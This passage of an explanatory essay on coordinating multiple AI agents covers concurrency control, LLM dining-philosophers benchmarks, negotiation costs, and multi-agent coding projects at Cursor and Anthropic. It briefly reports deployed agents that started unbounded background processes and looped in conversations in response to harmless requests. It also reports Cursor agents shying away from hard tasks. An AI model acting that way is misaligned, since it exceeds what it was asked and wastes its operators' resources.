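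If the first agent is ranked ahead of the second, it sets *x* to 4 and is never notified of changes to *y*. The second agent, which has set *y* to 4 based on the old *x*, receives one notification, changes *y* to 2 and stops. Running the agents in order would have produced the same values.

The same reasoning works for any number of agents. Notifications go only from earlier-ranked to later-ranked agents, so they can never form a loop. The first agent never has to revise its work because of the others. Once it has finished, the second receives no more notifications and can finish too, and so on down the order. The run therefore ends, provided that each agent would finish alone and handles each notification in a limited number of steps.

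Circular waiting is also impossible in CoAgent because, as under wound-wait, an agent never waits for a later-ranked one. Agents take no locks, and an agent has to wait only before an action it can't undo, until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten workloads with two agents each. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with email and calendars, and five from AIOpsLab, in which agents repair a live cluster. The original tasks don't conflict, so the researchers wrote a second task for each that would cause a textbook conflict. A trial counted as correct if the final state matched what the agents would have produced by running one after the other, in either order. All agents used deepseek-v4-flash, a low-cost model. The researchers ran each method ten times on each workload.

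The table shows speed and token use relative to running the agents one at a time. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and they largely determine its cost.

| | Speed | Tokens | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordination** | about 1.5× | about the same | none |
| **Two-phase locking** | 1.04× | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| **Optimistic concurrency control** | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts |
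| **CoAgent** | 1.4× | 1.15× | no deadlocks or aborts |

Uncoordinated agents were the fastest, but only 13% of their trials were correct. CoAgent came close to their speed, and its correctness was about 5% below that of running the agents one at a time. Locking gained almost nothing because both agents began by reading widely and so held many shared locks. As soon as each tried to change something the other had read, they deadlocked.

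In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received the right notification but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

### The canary case

One of the ten workloads is the cluster failure in which agent B made a trial copy of a service before agent A had repaired the original. Engineers call such a copy a canary, because a small share of users try it before everyone else. Lyu and colleagues ran the workload under each method, and it took 50.2 seconds with the agents running one after the other:

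| | Time | Canary's version | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordination** | 31.8 s | bad | both agents reported success |
| **Two-phase locking** | 53.1 s | good | deadlock after about 16 s; B lost its work |
| **Optimistic concurrency control** | 63.7 s | good | B failed the final check and lost about 32 s of work |
| **CoAgent** | 32.8 s | good | B changed one setting |

Under two-phase locking, the system broke the deadlock by aborting B. B started again but immediately needed something that A had locked, so it had to wait until A finished. In all, B waited about 21 seconds. Under optimistic control, B had begun by inspecting the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs invalidated something B had read. B had to start again without knowing which of its steps were affected.

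Under CoAgent, A repaired the original service 15.7 seconds into the run, and the runtime sent B the new version number. Both agents kept working. At its next step, B checked the service, concluded that only the canary's version was wrong and corrected it with one command. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after A's repair, compared with about 29 seconds for the abort and restart under optimistic control. The run used 20% more tokens than running the agents one after the other.

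This case suits CoAgent well because the notification identified the one setting that B had to change, and the rest of B's work was still valid. If A had replaced the service with a completely different one, B might have had to redo nearly everything.

The researchers also designed all ten workloads to guarantee a conflict, so the results show how the methods compare when agents clash, but not how often agents clash in ordinary work. If conflicts were rare, optimistic control would seldom abort anything and its disadvantage would shrink. The tests never included more than two agents. In a team of ten, the last-ranked agent might receive notifications from nine others and would have more chances to misjudge one.

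### When an agent misjudges a change

CoAgent guarantees serializable results only if agents judge every notification correctly. A lock doesn't depend on their judgment, because it stops an agent whether or not the agent understands why.

Other experiments suggest that the content of the notification matters a lot. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, had agents answer questions from files. They put a false fact in a file, let the agent read it and then restored the original. Without notice of the change, three models gave the right answer in 20, 15 and 24 of 40 tasks. An alert that named the changed file raised this to 26, 23 and 31. In one model's runs, agents that read the file again after an alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 6 of 22 for those that did not.

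*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested notifications that include the new value, as CoAgent's do. Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the model had seen it. It succeeded in none of 16 tasks without a notice, in 2 with a reminder to check the location, and in 15 when the reminder also showed the new location. When the model had to approve insurance claims instead, it succeeded every time without a notice, but the instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted it to check.

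A runtime can also correct the agent's information directly. Liu and colleagues' system replaces outdated text in the agent's context, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. With this system, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. But it doesn't revise plans or decisions that an agent has already based on the old text, whereas CoAgent's agents have to make those revisions.

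Such repairs can be hard when the update comes late. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed maths and programming problems while models were working on them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the changes came late, often because a model treated the update as doubtful and continued with its original reasoning. A short statement that the update was genuine solved this on the easier maths problems but not on the harder ones. CoAgent's agents have an easier task because they receive notifications between steps rather than during reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested mainly smaller open-weight models, so stronger models may do better.

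### Writing the judgement into the rule

Designers can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by stating in advance which changes matter. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund can still go ahead if the customer's name changes or the limit drops to £90, but not if the limit drops to £50 or another worker has already paid it. The paper's system records such conditions with the pending action and rechecks those that a change affects. In 210,000 runs covering 15 kinds of change, it always made the decision that the developers had specified.

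*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such conditions with ordinary version checks. In its database tests, version checks stopped 80% of the actions that were still safe despite a change. Explicit conditions stopped none of these, and they let no unsafe action through when they covered the danger. They missed all five dangers that the researchers had deliberately left out.

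Explicit conditions are therefore very reliable against dangers the designer foresees, but they are no help with others. An agent's judgement can cover unforeseen cases, though it sometimes fails even in simple ones. A designer could use explicit conditions for the most serious known dangers and leave other changes to the agent's judgement.

### Actions that cannot be undone

CoAgent can't reverse a payment or an email, so it holds such actions back until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. If the last-ranked agent has to email a customer, the email isn't sent until the slowest of the others has finished. An agent that mostly takes such actions gains little from running alongside the others.

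In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, every tool that changed something had a working inverse. A separate agent, starting with no tools, built 25 for CoAgent during 71 cluster tasks, and 12 of them changed something. An agent with these tools completed 63 tasks, while one that typed its own commands completed 45. The agent with the tools also took 20% less time and cost 14% less. This shows that the approach is practical on a cluster, but the experiment didn't test conflicts between agents. Inverses are probably rarer in work that involves customers or money.

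An inverse also restores only the system's state and can't reverse what happened in the meantime. The bad canary did no harm in the seconds before B corrected it, because no users had access to it yet. But if an agent briefly shows the wrong price in a shop, restoring the old price does not cancel the orders customers placed at the wrong one.

CoAgent's guarantee also covers only actions that pass through its runtime. If a human engineer changes the cluster directly, the runtime will not notify the agents. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) similarly notes that several such systems observe agents' actions in different ways, so each system's guarantee is limited to what it controls.

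### Who chooses the order

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches the order fixed at launch, but the proof holds for any order. In the canary case, the choice of order hardly matters. If B had ranked first, the runtime would have notified A about the new canary, and A would have repaired it along with the other services. The result would have been the same, although A would have done the extra work.

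When two agents want the last seat on a flight, the higher-ranked one gets it. The first-ranked agent also never has to revise its work or wait to send an email, while the last-ranked agent may have to adjust to everyone else. If all the agents work for one principal, this may not matter much, and the designer can rank first the agent whose work would be hardest to redo. But agents with different principals would all want to be first.

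A high rank is therefore an endowment in Mnookin and Kornhauser's sense. CoAgent doesn't let its agents trade ranks, so an agent with an urgent deadline can't bargain for an earlier place with one that can wait. A designer could let them bargain over their ranks before launch, with a limited number of turns and a default order if they don't agree. But that default order would affect how much an agent has to offer for each place, as the default did for the test machine.

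## Which approach keeps agents from getting stuck?

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965, is the standard test of whether agents that share resources get stuck. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each waits for the neighbour on the right to put one down, and nobody ever eats.

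In *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin proved that dining philosophers cannot rule out getting stuck if they are identical, follow the same deterministic program and have nobody to direct them. If they all start in the same state and always act at the same moment, they make the same move at every step and end up in the same state again. If one philosopher ever ate, all five would be eating at once, which would take ten forks, and they have only five. Sending messages doesn't help, because identical deterministic philosophers would all send the same ones.

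Random choice helps agents avoid getting stuck. In Lehmann and Rabin's solution to the dining philosophers problem, each philosopher tosses a coin to choose which fork to pick up first. If the other fork isn't free, the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. When all five act in step, they get stuck only if every coin lands the same way, with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. The probability of this happening three times in a row is 1 in 4,096. An unlucky philosopher could still starve, so Lehmann and Rabin also described a version in which philosophers who have just eaten give way to hungry neighbours.

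Other solutions also work by making the philosophers act differently from one another. One is the resource ordering that databases use. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and everyone must take the lower-numbered fork first, four philosophers start on one side, and the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, starts on the other. A fixed rule that treats everyone alike does not help, and one such rule, "Take the left fork first", causes the deadlock.

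### Copies of one model at the table

*DPBench*, by Najmul Hasan and Prashanth BusiReddyGari, has a copy of the same language model play each philosopher. At each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. The second version of the benchmark adds two models and, for comparison, players that move at random. The table shows how often five philosophers deadlocked, with 95% confidence intervals for the simultaneous runs. Each condition had 20 or 30 runs.

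| | All move at once | One moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 25% (11–47%) | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 55% (34–74%) | 60% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 70% (48–86%) | 25% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 77% (59–88%) | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 90% (74–97%) | 0% |
| **Random moves** | 13% (5–30%) | 0% |

Random players deadlocked less often than any of the models, though the difference from GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. But they ate less than the three best models, at about 0.30 meals per step compared with 0.45.

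The models failed much as Lehmann and Rabin's proof would suggest. In one run with three philosophers, each copy of GPT-5.2 decided to follow a "consistent order" by taking its right fork first, and they deadlocked immediately. A consistent order can prevent deadlock, but only if the forks are numbered and every philosopher follows the same numbering, whereas "right first" means a different fork for each philosopher.

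Moving one at a time did not make the problem much easier for copies of Claude Opus 4.5, even though each agent could see what the others had just done. The copies spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini. In many runs, no agent ever held two forks or released one before time ran out. *DPBench* counts such runs as deadlocks, although the agents could have continued if any of them had put a fork down.

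### An ordering rule or a conversation

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to cure the deadlocks of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most often. All these runs had five philosophers moving at once:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 0.15 |
| **One round of messages** | 87% | 0.14 |
| **Three rounds of messages** | 0% | 0.56 |
| **Five rounds of messages** | 5% | 0.53 |
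| **Advice to predict the neighbours' moves** | 5% | 0.59 |
| **Advice to wait a turn or two now and then** | 0% | 0.28 |
| **Ordering rule** | 0% | 0.73 |

The ordering rule, one paragraph in the prompt, told even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take their left. If the first fork wasn't free, they had to wait without picking up the other. At a table of five, two pairs of neighbours reach for the same fork first. The loser in each pair waits without a fork, so the five can never deadlock by each holding one fork and waiting for another.

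The rule produced the most meals but shared them less equally than conversation did. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the rule scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. The rule's scores were the same in every run.

One round of messages failed because each agent sent its message together with its move, so its neighbours read about the plan after the agent had carried it out. In the longer conversations, agents exchanged several messages before anyone moved and could change their plans in response. The extra rounds would not have helped if the agents had been identical, but each had its own name, and a model's answers vary somewhat from one query to the next.

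The first version of *DPBench* tested only a single round of communication, which raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65%. Agents did what they had announced in only 29% to 44% of cases. Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that communication did not solve the problem and that developers might need locks or arbiters. In the second version, they attribute deadlock to how the agents interact rather than to the models' abilities, and recommend either an explicit ordering rule or several rounds of negotiation before any agent acts.

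The evidence for the ordering rule is stronger than the evidence for conversation. With 20 runs per condition, an observed deadlock rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so the experiment cannot distinguish three rounds of conversation from five, or either from the ordering rule. But a proof shows that the ordering rule cannot deadlock if the agents follow it, so the runs only had to show that they do. The only evidence for conversation is from the runs, which all used one model that Google has since replaced with much stronger ones.

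Smaller groups are also more likely to deadlock, because fewer agents have to make the same choice for all of them to block one another. Increasing the number of philosophers from five to ten, with no other change, cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%. With three philosophers, even random players deadlocked about 60% of the time.

### Newer models

Stronger models still deadlock. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) describes a similar test in which five agents took turns in random order and could see whether their forks were free. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones because each agent was prompted to eat as many meals as possible, whereas the earlier prompt set the goal of a high total and fair shares.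 The agents could not send messages, and there were no random players for comparison.

The same experiment shows that agents can avoid deadlock and still get nothing done. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but its philosophers never ate. Each agent had five turns and needed three for a meal, so each could eat at most once and a table could produce at most five meals. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 2.6 meals and GPT-5.4 about 1.4. The scoring formula still put Mistral-Small close to Claude because most of the points were for avoiding deadlock.

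Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, came closer to Lehmann and Rabin's conditions with two models from late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve agents travelled around a three-lane track, six in each direction. Every move came from a fresh query to the same model, with no name, memory or messages, and each agent saw only nearby cells. When a blocked agent met the same situation in the next round, Claude changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. If two blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agents change their answers independently, it would take about ten rounds on average before either tried something new.

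Wang then gave the agents a die, a tool that randomly picks one of their possible moves using weights they choose. The prompt did not tell them when to use it, but both models rolled often when they met another agent head-on and almost never when the lane ahead was clear. With the die, GPT-6.2 Astra resolved about half of its head-on encounters in the same round, up from about a fifth, and the number of blocked agents fell from about three to fewer than one and a half. Claude's answers already varied enough without the die, which only delayed its traffic from settling into one-way lanes. These are early results from only eight runs.

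The agents needed a real die because language models are poor at acting randomly on request. When Wang told models to choose between two states with given probabilities, they always returned the more likely one. One model replied that it had no random number generator. Advice to wait occasionally worked for Gemini in *DPBench*, perhaps because waiting and grabbing seemed about equally good there. Still, a designer who wants agents to act randomly should have the runtime make the random choice.

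Agents can also get stuck in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone. In another of Wang's experiments, 81 agents on a grid each had to pick one of three roles that none of its neighbours had. All had the die, but only Claude Opus 5.5 regularly used it to accept an extra clash temporarily. It reached an arrangement without clashes after 22 rounds in one run and 34 in another. GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models still had between 17 and 22 clashes after 40 rounds. When Wang asked for reasons, Claude's replies gave Lehmann and Rabin's argument that a neighbour in the same position would make the same choice, so only chance could separate them.

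Models seem to be better at writing a rule in advance than at improvising one during a conflict. *TraceFix* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a protocol and a program checks every state the agents could reach. In the dining philosophers problem, the model's first protocol made the philosophers pick up forks in a fixed order. With seven philosophers, the program checked about 867,000 states, and the protocol passed.

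### Agents from different developers

Agents from different developers may not share habits the way copies of one model do, and they may meet without any chance to agree on a convention. Researchers call coordinating under these conditions zero-shot coordination. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested it with small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

A tie-break prevents a clash only if both agents know they are using the same one. In one game, one agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp to help the other guess which, but they haven't agreed on what the lamp means. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the lamp on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took the lamp to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Many agents relied on alphabetical order, but that depends on the language: "cat" comes before "dog" in English, while in German *Hund* (dog)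 comes before *Katze* (cat). An agent that uses alphabetical order to settle a conflict over a test machine without telling the other agent runs the same risk.

More capable models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5 never chose the safe option when it reasoned briefly, but chose it 74% of the time when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it at most 11% of the time, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2.

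Hayler and colleagues also wrote a short guideline that developers could share. Under it, agents should avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention or division of roles. With this guideline, the four models that the researchers paired with one another in the lamp game all chose the safe option every time.

The guideline was less useful in a game that requires an arbitrary division of roles. Two agents have to cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to go first. Without the guideline, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of runs and copies of GPT-5.2 in 10%. With it, GPT-5.2's failure rate did not change, but Grok's rose to 30% because each copy waited for the other to step onto the bridge. Grok's average score still improved a great deal because the collapses stopped, and a standoff lowers the score far less than a collapse.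 An arbitrary rule such as "the agent whose name comes first crosses first" would have been a better guideline for this game.

The same models rarely failed in a tunnel with one narrow spot, where two agents had to swap ends. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 runs, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2%. Symmetry is a risk for language-model agents, but some layouts give them enough chances to get past each other.

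### Livelock and talk without end

Agents that back away from a conflict can fall into livelock, like two robots that keep stepping back from a doorway and forward again at the same moment. Restarts can cause a similar problem in databases. Lyu and colleagues argue that deadlocks become routine under two-phase locking when agents hold locks while they reason for minutes. The system can break each deadlock by aborting an agent, but if it keeps aborting the same one, or aborts both and lets them restart together, they may make no progress.

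Random back-off is the usual way to stop agents from clashing repeatedly. After a clash, each agent waits for a random time, and the range of possible times doubles after every further clash. Suppose two agents choose between two waiting times after the first clash, four after the second and eight after the third. They pick the same time with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so they clash on all three retries only once in 64 cases. An agent that keeps drawing long waits can still be held up. Ageing priorities protect against this by raising an agent's rank the longer it waits, much as PIBT does for warehouse robots.

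Conversations can also drag on without agreement, even when the agents have nothing to disagree about. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents tried to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. Of 600 runs without saboteurs, only 41.6% ended with everyone on the same number, and most of the failures hit the 50-round limit. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%.

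A fixed rule such as "everyone adopts the lowest number proposed" would have produced agreement after one round. The agents used two small open-weight models. Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 15.8%, so current frontier models would probably do much better. Mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none in either case.

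*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures to agree in groups that did include saboteurs, though so few that a suitable algorithm would have reached agreement. Putting the agents inside such an algorithm, which filters their proposals by a fixed rule, restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from all the others.

Agents outside the laboratory also get stuck in conversations. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes deployed agents with access to email, chat and files that got into long conversational loops and used up computing resources. In response to harmless requests, they also started background processes with no stopping condition.

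Most software for building agents includes a cap on how many steps an agent can take in one run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several, including limits on turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK and on iterations in LangChain. LangChain's documentation warns that removing its cap may cause infinite loops. A cap works only if it covers the whole loop. If agent A's message starts a new run of agent B, and B's reply starts a new run of A, each run can stay within its own limit while the exchange continues. A cap also leaves the conflict unresolved unless the designer has set a default outcome.

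### Language models that free stuck robots

A language model can also help from outside, by noticing that other agents are stuck and telling them what to do. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMDR*, added one to path planners that had learned by trial and error and often deadlocked in crowded warehouses. The system works in cycles:

1. The learned planner simulates the robots' next 16 steps.
2. The language model reads the first four steps and looks for robots that stand still or wander without getting closer to their targets.
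3. It groups stuck robots that are close together and picks a strategy for each group. Either one robot leads while the others make way, or all of them spread out.
4. PIBT turns these priorities into moves without collisions.

In a simulated warehouse with 64 robots, Seo and colleagues' system raised one planner's success rate from 1% to 83% and another's from 14% to 74%. With only four robots, the planners almost always succeeded without it. The language model's share of the gain is unclear because the system was not compared with PIBT alone or with a simple rule for spotting stalled robots. In a smaller test with the second planner, the system succeeded 71% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% with the much stronger GPT-4o, which suggests that much of the gain came from the fixed parts of the system.

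*Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed rule to detect deadlocks and a language model to try to resolve them. The robots had to stay within radio range of one another, so one stuck robot could hold up the whole group. The rule detected a deadlock when the robots' average speed fell below a threshold while they were still far from their goals. The language model then named a leader and gave it a route, and the others followed for 100 steps. A separate controller prevented collisions throughout, so a bad route could waste time but not cause a crash.

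Garg and colleagues designed these tests to cause deadlock, and without help the robots never reached their goals. When the leader and route were chosen at random, fewer than half arrived. Most of the language models did better than both random choice and a standard route-search algorithm. In large groups, a fixed rule chose the leader and the model supplied only the route. Both teams name the models' cost or response time as an obstacle to using them in real time.

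### What would settle the matter

A proof can show whether a rule enforced by the runtime prevents deadlock. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, agents that can only take forks in numerical order cannot deadlock, however badly they reason, as long as each one eventually finishes eating. It is much less certain how often current models get stuck when they negotiate, or when an ordering rule appears only in their prompts.

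An experiment could answer this by testing current models at the same table under four conditions: no help, an ordering rule in the prompt, the same rule enforced by the runtime, and several rounds of negotiation, with a cap on the number of rounds and a default outcome if the agents don't agree. It would need agents that act at random for comparison, and it should count meals as well as deadlocks so that idle agents don't look successful. Some tables should mix models from different developers, and some should let agents move whenever they are ready, since acting simultaneously is the hardest case.

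Future tests should also make some philosophers hungrier than others. In the existing tests, all of them want the same thing equally, so negotiation can only help them get out of deadlock. If some meals were urgent, the experiment could show whether negotiation gets those philosophers fed sooner, and how many extra deadlocks that causes.

Finally, the tests need far more runs. If no deadlock occurs in *n* runs, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*. That upper limit is about 15% after 20 clean runs, and it takes 300 to lower it to about 1%. Even then, a test machine that handles 100 conflicts a day could deadlock once a day.

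## What rigidity costs and what talking costs

A fixed rule that never deadlocks can still give the test machine to the agent that would benefit less from it. Negotiation that finds the agent that would benefit more takes time and tokens. Suppose two agents want the machine tonight and only one can have it. Using it is worth 10 or 4 to each agent, with equal probability, and each agent knows only its own value.

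A priority order that ignores these values gives the machine to an agent whose use is worth 7 on average. The best allocation gives it to an agent with a value of 10 whenever there is one. Both values are 4 in only a quarter of cases, so the best allocation yields

¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5.

Truthful negotiation can therefore add at most 1.5 per conflict, so it is worthwhile only if the negotiating uses up less value than that. The gain is small because a blind rule usually does no harm. The two values are equal in half of conflicts, and the rule picks the right agent by luck in another quarter. It loses 6 only in the remaining quarter.

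If the high value is *H*, the low value is *L* and each agent has the high value with probability *p*, negotiation can add *p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*):

| High value | Low value | Chance of the high value | Negotiation pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 50% | 24.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 4 | 1% | 0.95 |

Negotiation that uses up 1 unit of value per conflict is worthwhile when each use of the resource is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, but not when it is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4. Rare emergencies justify little negotiation. If one use in a hundred is worth 100, negotiating every conflict is not worth even 1 unit each time. A fixed rule with an exception for emergencies, like the one for ambulances at Dresner and Stone's crossroads, would provide most of the benefit of negotiating.

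As the number of agents grows, the losses from talking grow faster than the gains. With four agents and values of 10 or 4, the best allocation yields 9.6 on average, which is 2.6 more than a blind rule, and this advantage can never exceed 3 however many agents there are. Four agents form six pairs, so if every pair has to talk and each conversation reduces the total value by 0.5, the loss is 3, which outweighs the gain of 2.6. With two agents, talking would still be worthwhile.

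All this assumes that agents tell the truth, since talk achieves nothing if every agent claims a 10. Agents could prove their need by giving something up, such as computing time that nobody else receives. Suppose the machine goes to the agent that claims the higher value, with a coin toss to settle ties. Claiming a 10 instead of a 4 raises an agent's chance of winning from ¼ to ¾, which is worth 2 to an agent whose true value is 4. To deter false claims, agents that claim a 10 must therefore give up at least 2. On average one of the two agents has a 10, so together they give up an average of 2 per conflict and keep 6.5, less than the 7 they would get from a blind rule. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008) studies this problem in general and finds that a lottery is best in some settings, an auction in others, and sometimes neither. In the example, requiring this sacrifice beats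 a coin toss only if the high value is above 12.

### Locks at Cursor

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tried to run large numbers of agents on one project. At first all the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

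A single lock limits how much work a team can do, however many agents it has. If each agent needs the lock for 40% of its working time, the team can do at most the work of 1/0.4 = 2.5 agents. If each needed it for five seconds in half an hour, one lock could serve 360 agents. Cursor's agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, asked for one they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock. A database avoids most of these mistakes by setting and releasing the locks itself, so much of the slowdown probably came from making the agents manage the locks.

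Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, since no agent took responsibility for hard problems. The concurrency checks may also have contributed, because they are most likely to reject changes from long tasks.

The third design separated planners from workers. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then add to the same code with few conflicts. In almost a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says that Cursor never meant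 the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws.

This design reduced conflicts mainly by dividing the work better. Cursor had also built an integrator role to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Cursor has described another swarm whose agents learn of design changes when their own code stops compiling. They find a comment in the code that explains the change and update their work to match. The agents still exchange information, but only those affected by a change have to read about it.

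### Task locks in the C compiler project

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that also used locks, with much better results. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that translates C code into machine code. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel.

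An agent claimed a task by adding a lock, a small text file named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, submitted the result and removed its lock. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found the agents could resolve them. The agents could not message each other, and none was in charge.

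These locks caused little delay because an agent that failed to get one could do something else. But this didn't work when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. Each agent then found different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again without a better lock or a message channel.

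The two projects differed in several ways that could explain the results. Cursor's agents shared one lock on one file and managed it themselves, while Anthropic's had a separate lock for each task and git rejected duplicate claims. The projects also used different models and worked on different programs. Neither team compared two methods on the same work with everything else unchanged, and Cursor changed its agents' roles at the same time as its locking. Each company was also reporting on its own products. The projects show that simple task claims can work on a large scale and that badly managed locks can ruin a team's throughput. Neither team tried negotiation, so the results don't show whether it would have done better.

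### How much caution costs

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) used more controlled tests to compare locks with a form of optimistic control in which each agent works from a fixed snapshot of the data. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The snapshot method used about 8% more tokens on one workload and showed no clear increase on the others. Optimistic control is much more expensive when nearly every task conflicts, as in the tests by Lyu and colleagues.

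A cautious rule also delays agents that would not have clashed. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, measured this with 30 pairs of coding tasks, half of which conflicted. Before any coding, a language model listed the parts of each file that each agent would probably change. A fixed program let the two agents work at the same time only if their lists did not overlap. Nikolaev ran each pair three times, and counted a run as a success if both features worked in the combined code:

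| | Successful runs | Harmless pairs made to take turns | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordination** | 23.3% | 0% | 134 s |
| **Fixed check before coding** | 50.0% | 93.3% | 188 s |
| **Always taking turns** | 50.0% | 100% | 181 s |

The check more than doubled the success rate by making almost all the agents take turns. But it was no more reliable than a rule that always made them take turns, and the planning made it slightly slower.

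Nikolaev also tried a more permissive version, which reserved only the changes an agent was sure to make and let it request others as it worked. Only 13.3% of harmless pairs had to take turns under this version. But the program stopped the run whenever an agent tried to change something not on its list, which happened in 46 of 90 runs, and the success rate fell to 22.2%. In 45 of those 46 runs, the list included the right file but not the right part of it. The rule could not distinguish a reasonable addition from a real violation, the kind of question agents could settle by talking.

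Simple claims on whole tasks can add much less overhead. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log in which to claim work. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful throughput more than tripled. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claimed files by chat in two runs, and one failed because both agents announced their claims at the same moment and neither noticed the overlap. All seven runs succeeded when the system rejected conflicting claims, but these are too few runs to prove much.

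### Taking turns or talking

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of a fixed order with conversation. Two agents received requests from different users to change the same code. Some requests were contradictory, meaning the obvious ways to carry them out clashed. For example, one user might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization while another wants it in descending order, and both agents replace the same line. Other requests were complementary, so the agents only had to agree on details such as the name of a shared function. In every case, a single piece of code could satisfy both users.

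The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, and how many tokens it used relative to one agent that had both. The token counts give more weight to expensive kinds of token.

| | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: tokens | Complementary: success | Complementary: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent with both requests** | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| **A finishes, then B starts** | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
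| **Both at once, unaware of each other** | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| **Both at once, free messaging** | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| **Both at once, agreed checkpoints** | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| **Both at once, messaging, each told the other's request** | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

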